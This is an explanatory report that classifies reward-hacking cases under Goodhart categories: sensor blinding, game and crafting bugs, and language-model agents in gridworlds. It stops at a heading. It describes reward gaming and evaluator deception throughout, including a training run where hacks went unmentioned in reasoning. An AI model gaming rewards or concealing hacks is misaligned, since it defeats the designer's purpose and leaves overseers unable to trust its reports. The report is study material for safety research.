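# The six sources of reward hacking in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the four kinds of Goodhart failure

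## The two lists and how a case is assigned to a category

Reward hacking is a failure of AI training in which a system scores well on the measure its designers gave it by behaving in a way that defeats their purpose. The term belongs to reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training software to make a sequence of decisions. The software, called the agent, observes its situation and takes an action. Its environment then changes and returns a new observation and a number, called the reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the agent's policy as the rule for choosing its next action from its current state. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

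Designers can seldom measure exactly what they want, so they reward something they can measure. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes the ground truth reward, which would express the intended objective exactly, from the proxy reward used in training. Designers hope that increasing the proxy will also advance the goal. Here G stands for the goal and M for the proxy. For a chatbot, M is often a reward model, a neural network trained to predict how people would rate an answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between G and M the proxy gap, and defines reward hacking as training shifting a system towards outputs that maximise M while G gets worse. Its examples include wordy or flattering answers and coding agents that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass.

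"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) lists six sources of reward hacking, which are features of a task or system that make a gameable reward likely. In 2017 and 2018, Scott Garrabrant and David Manheim described four mechanisms of Goodhart failure, which are ways a proxy diverges from a goal once something optimises the proxy.

### The six sources

The list of sources comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It describes the risks in terms of ordinary machine learning practice, because the researchers thought that the focus on superintelligent machines in public discussion invited speculation.

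"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" groups five problems by where in the process things go wrong. Negative side effects and reward hacking both arise when the designer writes down the wrong objective. Scalable oversight is the problem of a designer who can judge results properly but cannot do so often. In the last two problems, the objective is right but things go wrong in learning, either because the system has to try things out (safe exploration) or because it meets conditions unlike those it trained in (robustness to distributional shift).

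"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates all five problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot. The robot may knock over a vase because that route is quicker, or treat a stray phone like a stray sweet wrapper. It may put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while experimenting, or apply what it learned in offices to a factory floor. In reward hacking, an easy solution formally satisfies the objective but, in the paper's words, "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". For example, a robot rewarded for an office free of messes might cover them with something it cannot see through.

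They then gave six ways in which this can come about:

1. Partially observed goals: the agent perceives the world imperfectly, so the designer rewards what it perceives.
2. Complicated systems: the more complex the agent and the more strategies open to it, the likelier it is that some exploit exists, just as longer programs have more bugs.
3. Abstract rewards: some rewards refer to concepts that a neural network has to learn, and certain inputs make such networks badly wrong.
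4. Goodhart's law: the designer picks a measure that ordinarily goes along with success, and hard optimisation breaks the connection.
5. Feedback loops: part of the objective reinforces itself until it drowns out what the designer meant to measure.
6. Environmental embedding: some physical device has to compute the reward, and a capable enough agent could tamper with it.

Amodei and colleagues argue that wrong objectives seem to come from "general causes" that make the right one hard to choose, and that work on a cause could help with many systems at once. This is their reply to the view that each hack is one designer's mistake, to be fixed by choosing the objective with more care. Each entry on the list therefore describes what made the designer's job difficult. It need not describe what happens to M and G when training begins, and some entries describe this much more fully than others.

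"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, as one of its six sources of reward hacking. It doesn't divide the law into Garrabrant's four kinds, which he had not yet published.

### The four categories

Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in 2017 that Goodhart's law covers at least four different phenomena. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) developed the proposal more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of that work, Garrabrant illustrated each category with basketball. Height correlates with skill, but a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good as the best player, who is only 6'3" (regressional). The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8'11" and needed leg braces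 to walk (extremal). Someone who wants to be taller might take up basketball because good players are tall, but playing will not make them grow (causal). Players hoping for a professional career might lie about their height (adversarial).

In the formal version, a regulator wants a high value of the goal G(s), where s is the state of some system, but can act only on the proxy M(s). The regulator sets a threshold c and admits only the states in which M(s) is at least c. Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse.

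#### Regressional

Regressional Goodhart requires only an inexact measure. Let the measure be M = G + X, where G is the goal and X is random noise. A state with a high M probably has both a high G and a high X, so selecting for M selects for both.

The size of the effect is easy to work out when goal and noise are independent and both follow the normal distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula, which for means of zero comes down to this:

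expected G, given that M = m, equals m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))

Suppose that goal and noise each have variance 1. The fraction is then one half, so a state that scores 4 has an expected goal value of 2 and an expected noise of 2. (M has variance 2, so 4 is about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, and only about one state in 430 scores higher.) A better measure narrows the gap between the score and the expected goal value. If the noise variance is one quarter, the fraction rises to four fifths, and a state that scores 4 has an expected goal value of 3.2.

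This failure is mild. A score of 6 predicts a G of 3 and a score of 10 predicts a G of 5, so a higher M still means a higher G on average, though not as high as the score suggests. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score first rose with the proxy and then fell. They concluded that either the noise was not Gaussian or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved, because Gaussian noise cannot produce the fall. Wang and colleagues would not count the Gaussian case as reward hacking, since G does not get worse.

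It is unclear whether the case fits the definition of a Goodhart effect, because expected G is half of M at a score of 4 and at a score of 40, with no apparent collapse in the relationship. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online critique, makes a similar objection and concludes that "regressional Goodhart" is just the error that any imperfect measurement leaves behind. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental of the four, because no choice of inexact measure avoids it. These positions are closer than they look. An effect that accompanies every inexact measure is fundamental, but for the same reason it explains little about any particular failure unless noise is the only problem.

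#### Extremal

In extremal Goodhart, selecting for M pushes the system into states where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. This can happen in two ways.

In model insufficiency, the same relationship holds throughout, but the proxy is a simplification that fits only the region people have looked at. Manheim and Garrabrant write the proxy as M = G + G′, where G is the goal and G′ is an error that depends on the state. Suppose G = x − x²/100 and the designer has seen only values of x up to 5. At x = 5, G is 4.75, so M = x looks like an excellent proxy. But G peaks at 25 when x = 50, returns to zero at x = 100, and falls to −200 at x = 200, while M keeps rising.

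With a change in regime, the relationship itself differs on the far side of some boundary a:

G = M + p when M ≤ a, but G = M + q when M > a

One of their examples is an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds its design tolerance, so the relationship between measured wind speed and damage changes at the top of the scale. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) uses a more severe version, in which the relationship reverses above a threshold and every further gain in the metric harms the goal.

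A practical way to separate the two is to ask whether more and better data from the ordinary range would reveal the problem. Precise enough measurements below x = 5 would reveal the small squared term, and so the coming decline, but no amount of data from below a would reveal q.

#### Causal

A regulator can intervene to make a state happen instead of only selecting which states to admit or reject. This allows a further kind of failure, causal Goodhart, in which the action raises M by a route that does not pass through G or changes how M and G are related. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases by the variable that the regulator sets.

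The goal and the metric may be correlated because they share a cause. Suppose a factor X influences both, so that the goal is G = X + e₁ and the metric is M = X + e₂, where X, e₁ and e₂ are independent and each has variance 1. G and M then have a correlation of one half. If X is fixed at a high value, the correlation drops to zero, because only the error terms still vary. Their example is a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills, after which scores on one test are less useful for predicting scores on another. The pupils may be better off, since X raised both scores, but the teacher has lost a guide to further improvement.

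X may be an intermediary in the causal chain from G to M. Setting X then changes the metric but not the goal, and breaks the connection between them. The regulator may also set M directly, which is called metric manipulation. An example is a teacher changing students' grades when the students haven't learned anything.

This can happen even to someone with a perfect model of the wind. If they build many windmills where the model predicts strong wind, the windmills will slow the wind down and invalidate the model.

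Conversely, a case can involve a mistake about causes without being causal Goodhart. A regulator who overlooks a shared cause, and then only selects on M, gets extremal Goodhart or more severe regressional Goodhart. Other writers use "causal" more loosely. Gao and colleagues' example of causal Goodhart is a reward model that gives higher scores to long answers because informative answers tend to be long, so that selecting for its score yields length without quality. If selecting means generating many answers and keeping the one with the top score, nobody has intervened on anything, and the example is regressional or extremal by Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions.

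#### Adversarial

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goal. The regulator optimises M as a stand-in for its goal, G. The agent knows this and arranges for high values of M to coincide with its own goal rather than with G.

Manheim and Garrabrant have a small model of how this can work without any tampering. The regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus some other factor X. The agent moves first and favours states that score high on its own metric, which is its goal multiplied by X. Some of these states have a high X and a high value for the agent, while others have a strongly negative X and a strongly negative value for the agent. If X averages zero, the agent's metric alone is no guide to its goal. But the regulator then selects for a high score on its own metric, which tends to remove the states with negative X, and most of the remaining states suit the agent.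 They also include cobra effects, in which the regulator creates the problem by offering the agent an incentive.

In every variant of adversarial Goodhart, the second agent breaks the link between proxy and goal through noise, extremes or causal interference. The other three labels describe these mechanisms, so "adversarial" identifies who broke the link but not how.

### From definitions to verdicts

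No published work appears to have assigned all six sources to the four categories, so any assignment is an inference from the definitions and open to dispute where they are ambiguous. The nearest precedent, Krakovna and Kumar's *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (2019), uses a different classification of safety problems. It matches the choice of a workable but imperfect model of the objective with regressional Goodhart, badly designed proxies with extremal Goodhart, and tampering with causal Goodhart. Krakovna and Kumar were unsure where to draw the line between regressional and extremal, and they could not place adversarial Goodhart because an adversary can exploit any gap.

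The definitions turn into four questions that one can put to any case:

1. Does G still rise with M on average, so that noise explains the whole shortfall? Then the case is regressional.
2. Has optimisation taken the system into states unlike those in which M and G went together? Then it is extremal, and one can ask further whether the proxy was too simple or the relationship changed.
3. Does the gap vanish if one merely picks out high-scoring cases and does not bring them about? Then it is causal, and one can ask which variable the action changed.
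4. Does a second agent, with a goal of its own, break the link? Then it is adversarial, and one of the other three labels should describe the method.

A case can fit more than one category. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that the forms of Goodhart failure often occur together. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* adds that some of the categories have statistical definitions while the adversarial one refers to agents, which makes it hard to show that the categories are mutually exclusive or that they cover every case.

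A case can also fit none of the four kinds of Goodhart failure, and the correct answer is then "none". Suppose a programmer accidentally puts a minus sign in the reward, so that M = −G. Maximising M then minimises G, but M never had a useful relationship with G for optimisation to destroy. Noise didn't cause the failure, the system hasn't entered unfamiliar states, selecting high scores would be as bad as producing them, and no one else is involved.

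Garrabrant himself uses the question about picking out cases to recognise causal Goodhart, and this report calls it the sampling test. In a class whose grades nobody has changed, the pupils with high grades do know more, so selecting pupils by grade works well. The gap between grades and knowledge appears only when the teacher changes the grades, so that case is causal. Wadlow's case is not causal, because selecting taller and taller people from the existing population eventually reaches him without anyone intervening.

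A trained policy acts at every step, so in a trivial sense it causes every high score it gets. If that were enough, all reward hacking would be causal. The test is therefore whether G is also high in high-scoring states that arise when nothing is steering towards the score. If such states never arise without steering, the test cannot be run. With language models, one can sometimes run it directly with best-of-n sampling, which produces n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. If a gap between the score and G still appears under this selection, it cannot be purely causal. Gao and colleagues tried both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and the true score eventually declined under both.

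Whether a case is adversarial depends on who counts as a second agent. As a working convention, this report treats the trained system in all six sources as the designer's optimiser, the means by which the designer acts on M, and so not as a second agent. The published definitions give this some support. Manheim's essay *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* allows the regulator to be "Machine Learning, AI, or otherwise", and his paper on multi-agent failures groups reward hacking with the failures that occur when a single agent optimises a system. Gao and colleagues offer a serious rival definition, in which adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Under that definition, a sufficiently capable system would be its designer's adversary.

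The convention is a choice between these readings, and some cases would be categorised differently without it. Its main advantage is that it keeps the adversarial category useful. Amodei and colleagues remarked that a learning system is in some sense always the adversary of its reward function, because training favours the use of any exploitable flaw, whatever the designer intended. If that were enough to make a case adversarial, all six sources would qualify and the category would not distinguish between them.

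## Partially observed goals and the robot that closes its eyes

Amodei and colleagues point out that in real tasks, an agent that can observe only part of its environment seldom receives the correct reward, although most work on reinforcement learning assumes that it does. The cleaning robot's task is to make the office clean, but it can check the result only through a camera that gives an imperfect view of part of the office. A designer with no better instrument will reward the robot for what the camera shows. If the robot earns reward for seeing no messes, it can collect that reward by closing its eyes.

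### Closing the eyes

Suppose an office has ten messes and the robot has time to clean six of them. The goal G is minus the number of messes left at the end of the shift. The proxy M is minus the number of messes the robot sees at that point.

| Behaviour | Messes left | Messes seen | G | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans for the whole shift | 4 | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| Closes its eyes and does nothing | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

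Training responds only to M, so it favours closed eyes by four points, and the office ends up with six more messes.

When the robot's eyes are open, the messes determine the camera image and the image determines the score. When the robot closes its eyes, it holds the middle step, the image, constant, so the score is 0 whether the office has ten messes or none. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an intermediary intervention, one of their three forms of causal Goodhart.

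The sampling test leads to the same conclusion. If we photograph many offices that human cleaners look after, using a working camera in each, and pick out those where the camera shows no messes, those offices really will be clean, at least where the camera can see. The gap between M and G appears only when something acts on the camera's view.

The test requires working cameras. Suppose that a fifth of the offices are clean and that one camera in a hundred happens to be off. About 96% of the perfect scores then come from clean offices, so selecting for a perfect score still works well. If no office is ever clean, every perfect score comes from a camera that is off, and selecting for the score fails completely. This failure is extremal if the designer trusts readings from cameras that happen to be off, and causal if the robot switches its own camera off.

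The robot's own behaviour could also be called extremal. It can clean only six messes out of ten, so it cannot score above −4 with its eyes open. Every higher score comes from a region where M has stopped tracking G, much like the readings of a wind gauge above its design limit. Both labels fit these numbers, but the causal one is more useful for choosing a remedy. If extreme scores were the problem, capping the reward might help. Amodei and colleagues note that a cap cannot stop the robot from closing its eyes. Closing its eyes earns the robot 0, the same score as a spotless office, so a cap at 0 changes nothing. A cap at −4 gives both behaviours the same score, so the robot still has no reason to clean.

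### Random misses and blind spots

Now suppose the robot cannot close its eyes, but its camera misses each mess with probability one half, independently of the others. Half of all shifts leave two messes and half leave four, so the average is three. The camera reports no messes after a quarter of the two-mess shifts and a sixteenth of the four-mess shifts. A shift with a perfect score is therefore four times as likely to have left two messes as four, and the expected number left after such a shift is 2.4.

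A perfect score therefore overstates cleanliness, but higher scores still generally go with fewer messes. The expected number of messes left is 2.4 when the camera reports none, about 2.7 when it reports one, 3.2 when it reports two, and 4 when it reports three or four. This is regressional Goodhart, because expected G is the same at the two lowest scores and then rises with M up to the highest score, and noise explains the whole shortfall. The designer still gets a robot that cleans, because each mess it removes raises its expected score by half a point.

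The failure is different when the camera has a fixed blind spot, such as the floor under the desks. In an ordinary office, the same person cleans under the desks and everywhere else, so the visible floor is a fair guide to the whole room. A robot trained on the camera image can learn to ignore the space under the desks, or to sweep dirt into it. Either way, it raises M without improving part of G. This failure is causal, even though the camera is working as built, because picking the tidiest-looking of the ordinary offices would still find clean ones.

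All three robots fall under the same source on the 2016 list, partially observed goals, because each has an incomplete view of what its designer cares about. But one case is regressional and two are causal. The kind of Goodhart failure depends on whether the errors are random and whether the robot can cause them.

### The reward that would work

Amodei and colleagues also remark briefly that there is always a reward, defined on the agent's actions and observations, that is equivalent to the true objective. This bears directly on whether partial observation forces designers to use a bad proxy.

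The argument starts from a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is a decision problem where the agent receives only clues about the true state. From its record of actions and observations, the agent can compute a belief b, which assigns a probability b(s) to every possible state s. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule after each step. One can then treat the belief as the state and define a new reward:

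r(b, a) = Σ b(s) R(s, a), summed over all states s

R(s, a) is the true reward for taking action a in state s. The new reward, r, is the average true reward given everything the agent has done and observed. If the probabilities are right, any policy has the same expected total reward under r as under R, so the same policy is best for both.

In the office, this reward removes the robot's incentive to close its eyes. If the robot sees ten messes and then shuts its eyes without cleaning, its record includes both facts, so it still believes there are ten messes and its reward is −10. If it cleans six of them, its reward is −4. The new reward also corrects for random misses. In the earlier example, a shift after which the camera reported no messes would score −2.4 instead of 0.

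Amodei and colleagues say that the equivalent reward often involves complicated long-term dependencies and is prohibitively hard to use. A mess that the robot saw an hour ago still counts until something removes it, so the reward at any moment can depend on the robot's whole history. If ten places can each be clean or dirty, a belief has to cover 1,024 possible states, and with a hundred places it has to cover about 10³⁰. The designer must also know how often new messes appear and how often the camera misses one, and an error in either rate makes the reward a proxy again. If the designer wrongly assumes that messes tend to disappear by themselves, the robot can again gain reward by closing its eyes and waiting.

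A reward that matches the true goal exists even when the agent sees only part of the world, but it is usually impractical, so designers settle for something they can count. If a cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing few messes, it can succeed by closing its eyes. Rewarding it for each mess it cleans removes that incentive, but Amodei and colleagues observe that the robot may then create messes to clean up. Partial observation makes a poor proxy likely. Which kind of Goodhart failure follows depends on the proxy the designer picks and what the agent can do.

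### Watering tomatoes

In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues built a version of the closed-eyes problem into the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments laid out on grids. In one of them the agent's job is to water tomato plants. The grid also contains a bucket, which the agent can use to make every tomato look watered. The observed reward counts tomatoes that look watered, while a hidden reward, which the agent never receives, measures real watering. The bucket changes what the agent observes and leaves the plants dry. (Altering the sensor itself belongs under environmental embedding, another source on the 2016 list, and this environment lies close to the border.)

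Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds to text and ran four language models in them without any training on the task. The prompt showed the grid as characters and gave the model's own symbol, the four possible moves and the model's last four steps. It didn't state a goal or describe the reward. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps, spread over five random seeds.

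| Model | Hidden reward (maximum about 15) | Observed reward (maximum about 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3.41 | 13.26 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3.64 | 10.72 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.78 | 7.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The order by observed reward is the reverse of the order by hidden reward, so anyone who chose the model with the highest observed reward would get the one that watered least. The exception is Qwen3-235B-Instruct, whose two rewards were equal in every seed, as we would expect if it never used the bucket. However, it did poorly at the task, reaching only about a third of the maximum.

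The tomato case is causal Goodhart for the same reason as the robot that closes its eyes, because the gap between observed and hidden reward comes from the model interfering with its own observations. In episodes where the bucket apparently wasn't used, the two rewards matched perfectly. High scores went with poor watering even though nobody had trained the models on this reward, but that doesn't count against a causal explanation, since the comparison includes episodes in which a model had already interfered with its observations.

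It is less clear that the models were hacking a reward. They could not see one, so they may have gone to the bucket because it looked like something to collect or a place to reach. Çağatan and Zhao say only that the gaps are consistent with exploiting the observation channel. They report no check of whether missing instructions explained the failures with the tomatoes, but they did check this in another environment, Boat Race, where the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9.06 to 21.96, still far below the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached with no instructions.

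#### Training and the attempted fixes

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. Computing costs limited the training to four environments, which did not include tomato watering. Two of the four have a hidden reward that differs from the observed one. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a square that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and can collect it by stepping back and forth over a single tile.

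Before training, the models scored near the floor on both rewards. Training raised the observed reward much more than the hidden one:

- In Absent Supervisor, two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The third run stalled. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25, though its training stopped before it had converged.
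- In Boat Race, models of both sizes settled into the back-and-forth loop. Their observed reward was about 22 and their hidden reward ended near zero.

Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure of exploration. Their training method, GRPO, generates several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A language model can already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so it finds the exploit almost at once. If no attempt in the group takes the safe route, training cannot reinforce that route.

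They tried four remedies for this, and none worked. Assigning credit to individual steps as well as whole attempts led to the same behaviour. In Absent Supervisor, a prompt urging exploration delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it. Extending the model's record of its own moves from two steps to ten made no difference. A small bonus for randomness in the model's output had no effect on the exploits, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent.

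The paper's own results suggest a simpler explanation for why the remedies failed, which is that the reward favours the unwanted behaviour or barely discourages it. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps almost perfectly and earned an observed reward of 24.07, while the trained models earned about 22 from the loop, so discovering laps would have gained them only about two points. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut gives more reward whenever the supervisor is away. Better exploration cannot fix either problem. It might do harm in the tomato environment, where the highest possible observed reward is several times what honest watering can earn, because a more thorough search would be more likely to find the bucket.

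### Evaluators who see only part of the work

In the robot and tomato cases, the agent has an incomplete view, but with a language model it is often the person or program judging its work that does. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour, and earlier analyses assumed that those people see everything relevant. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when they don't.

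Lang and colleagues model the evaluator as "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that the person usually prefers the better of two options but makes mistakes, more often when the options are close. The person compares what they believe happened, which may differ from what did happen. Lang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions RLHF is guaranteed to produce one or both of the failures they call deceptive inflation and overjustification.

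In deceptive inflation, the system makes its performance look better than it is. A robot might push a mess into a cupboard before its owner looks in. In overjustification, the system sacrifices real performance to make a good impression. Suppose the robot can clean six messes, but its owner would notice only three of the improvements. If it cleans five and uses the remaining time to display the results, the owner credits it with all five. M rises from 3 to 5 while G falls from 6 to 5, and the owner's estimate becomes more accurate. Both failures are causal, since the system raises its score by changing how its work appears to the evaluator. But overjustification shows that giving the evaluator better information isn't enough if the system has to take time from the task to provide it.

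Lang and colleagues also asked what a designer could do if they knew exactly what the evaluators can see. Sometimes the evaluators' feedback then determines the true objective up to an added constant, which doesn't change which behaviour is best. In other realistic cases, several objectives fit the feedback equally well, and no amount of feedback would settle which is right. This is a harder limit than the one in the 2016 remark, because the belief-state reward assumes that the designer can already write down R, which is what the designer is trying to learn here.

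#### Training pressure on written reasoning

A language model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer, gives an evaluator another partial view of its work. If training puts pressure on that text, the model may hack less, or it may keep hacking and stop mentioning it. The second outcome occurred recently in a training run at Google.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions, while hacking-related terms became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

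If the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. By this rough calculation, hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it did mention fell only from about 89 to about 80.

This is a causal Goodhart failure, like the robot closing its eyes. At first the model mentioned most of its hacks in its reasoning, and an evaluator who reads the reasoning relies on those mentions. Training weakened the link between hacking and mentioning it. In a similar run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning made the model mention its hacks less often. The comparison doesn't explain why hacking itself became more common, but the most likely reason is that shortcuts kept earning reward on the task.

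## Complicated systems and bugs that pay reward

Even a designer who can see the goal perfectly has to write software that rewards it, and software has bugs. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" begins its discussion of reward hacking with an agent that finds a buffer overflow in its reward function. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, overwriting whatever is stored next to it. An agent might use this to get an extremely high reward. Training would then reinforce the exploit just as it reinforces real success, because the agent receives a number in either case.

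The "complicated systems" item on the 2016 list extends this worry from the reward function to the whole agent. The chance of a workable hack grows with the agent's complexity and its available strategies. The paper's example is the video game Super Mario, where a player can in principle make the console run arbitrary code from within the game.

### How the chance of a flaw grows

Suppose a system has n components, and each independently has a probability p of containing an exploitable flaw. The chance of at least one flaw is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

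| Components | Chance of a flaw, p = 0.1% | Chance of a flaw, p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 39% |

Making each component ten times more reliable protects about as well as using a tenth as many components. This is the argument for what Amodei and colleagues call careful engineering, which includes testing, formal verification and isolating the agent from its reward signal. They do not expect it to catch every bug.

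Real components are not independent. If all 1,000 were copies of the same code, they would share their flaws, and the chance of a flaw would be only 0.1%. But some flaws arise only when two working components interact. A thousand components form 499,500 pairs, so even a one-in-a-million chance of a flaw in each pair gives a 39% chance of at least one.

We have to look at particular bugs to see how the proxy M diverges from the goal G once an agent uses the flaw.

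### A scoring bug in Q\*bert

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used an evolution strategy to train neural networks to play eight Atari games. In each round, the program made 798 copies of a network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers and added random noise to each copy. Each copy played one game, and the program ranked the copies by the game's own score alone. It then combined the changes in the top 50 copies, giving the best ones more weight, to make the network for the next round.

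One of the games was Q\*bert, in which the player completes each level by hopping between platforms. In one solution, the agent completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. For reasons unknown to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the game did not advance to the second level, but the platforms began to blink and the score climbed to nearly 1 million before the time limit.

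The network couldn't always trigger the bug. Of 30 test games that differed only in their starting conditions, 22 ended with a low score. The best of the three long training runs on Q\*bert averaged 263,242 points, about what eight scores just under a million and 22 scores of a few thousand would give. The next best run averaged 16,673.

Here G is playing Q\*bert as its makers intended, by completing one level after another, and M is the score. The gap between them could be extremal, causal or none of the four kinds of Goodhart failure. It is not regressional, because noise does not explain why the highest scores went to games that had stopped at the first level. It is not adversarial, because no second agent with its own goal is involved.

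#### Extremal

There is a case for calling this extremal Goodhart, because scoring works differently once the platforms start to blink. Points record progress in ordinary play, but in the blinking state they accumulate without any. No amount of data from ordinary games would have revealed this change in regime. The boundary is a condition inside the game rather than a particular score, as it is in Manheim and Garrabrant's formula, since the agent's score is still ordinary when the bug begins.

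The sampling test gives some support to this reading. Suppose we collected a million games from ordinary players and picked the one with the highest score. If just one player had stumbled on the bug, that game would probably come first, so the gap can remain even when we only select among games. The robot that closes its eyes is different, because it can at most match the reward for a spotless office.

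#### Causal

The agent's jumps raise the score without the agent playing well, which fits the definition of causal Goodhart. Krakovna and Kumar also classify implementation flaws as causal. But we don't know which variable the jumps change. If they corrupt something in the game's memory that normally links progress to points, this is an intermediary intervention, like using the bucket in the tomato environment, and causal is the right label. If they only bring the game to a state that the scoring rule handles badly, they haven't interfered with the measurement.

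#### None

The agent optimised the number that the program produced, not the rules in the manual, so that number is M, bugs included. Amodei and colleagues likewise say that agents can game objective functions "or their implementation". Goodhart's law therefore applies even if "score points at Q\*bert" was a reasonable objective and the only mistake was in the code.

The Q\*bert bug also differs from the misplaced minus sign. The score was a good guide over most of the game and failed in one small part that a search for points was likely to find. "None" therefore fits bugs that make a reward wrong from the start, but not bugs that stay harmless until something optimises the reward.

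A better argument for "none" is that the researchers may have got what they wanted. Chrabaszcz and colleagues were comparing algorithms by score, and they listed finding the bug among their method's achievements. If the goal is points, M equals G and nothing has gone wrong. The label therefore depends on the researchers' purpose, which can't be determined from a benchmark score alone.

If the purpose was to play the game well, "extremal" is the best-supported label because it relies only on what the researchers saw. Calling the failure causal would require a fact about the program that they didn't have.

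The same study found a second way to score in Q\*bert, which it does not describe as a bug. The agent lured an enemy into following it off the edge of the platforms. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points to win the life back, and it repeated the cycle instead of completing the level. Even when the code is correct, an agent can score points without making progress if the rules of the game allow it.

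### Flawed rewards and under-constrained environments

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them new and told by the scientists involved. They divide reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. Either the reward is flawed and the designer has to revise it, or the environment is too loosely constrained and the designer has to fix a bug or enforce an unstated rule. They call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the environment together define the task.

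Dharna and colleagues' StarCraft II case shows how fuzzy the line is between an environmental weakness and a flawed reward. Researchers were training agents to command small armies, and the agents appeared to be learning to fight because their reward was rising. But when the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to leave the area in which they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, then took over and won. Because the researchers fixed this by changing the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over, Dharna and colleagues class it as an environmental weakness. They add that it would have counted as a flawed reward if the researchers had penalised the agents for the handover.

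This is causal Goodhart under either repair. M is winning, and G is the fighting skill of the trained agents. By leaving the area, the agents change whose skill the result measures. Among battles where they stay in control, picking the winners would still find the better fighters.

A bug in Minecraft led to another case of causal Goodhart. OpenAI researchers first trained a model to imitate human players, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for obtaining items. A glitch in the game's crafting menu could make an item appear in the player's inventory when the player hadn't made it. The reward function counted these items, although the player could not use them. The agent collected the reward for a crafting table without having a real one, and so could not make a pickaxe. In this case we know that the agent changed the inventory display, the variable that normally links making an item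 to receiving the reward.

These two cases and Q\*bert all belong under complicated systems, but they don't share a mechanism. A designer can't tell which kind of Goodhart failure to expect just from knowing that a system is complex enough to contain bugs.

#### What more capable agents find

The 2016 claim concerns the agent's available strategies as well as the amount of code, and several of the accounts support this. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The reward function recorded a success 40% of the time, far more often than they expected, because the agent was staying on the first level and eating something that made it hallucinate. Monsters then took on random appearances, and the reward function recorded a success when one of them looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms tested on the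 task had not found this strategy. The researchers suspected that theirs did because a language model had helped to shape its reward, which made it explore more effectively.

Writing programs gives an agent still more room. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model write code and an automatic evaluator run and score it. Alex Novikov, who worked on it, told Dharna and colleagues that this arrangement is probably more open to reward hacking than a search over more restricted objects. Some programs returned types of data that the evaluator hadn't been built to handle, while others returned answers that triggered unusual cases in the scoring. (A few altered the scoring process itself, which belongs under environmental embedding.)

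An agent may find an exploit and not settle on it. The OpenAI researchers also trained a version of their Minecraft model that had imitated only the first few minutes of human games, when players reliably make basic tools. The bug and the reward were the same as for the other model, but this version did not settle on the phantom-item exploit. The researchers hypothesized that it already had a strong tendency to craft properly, and that real tools lead to larger rewards later.

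### How often current agents cheat

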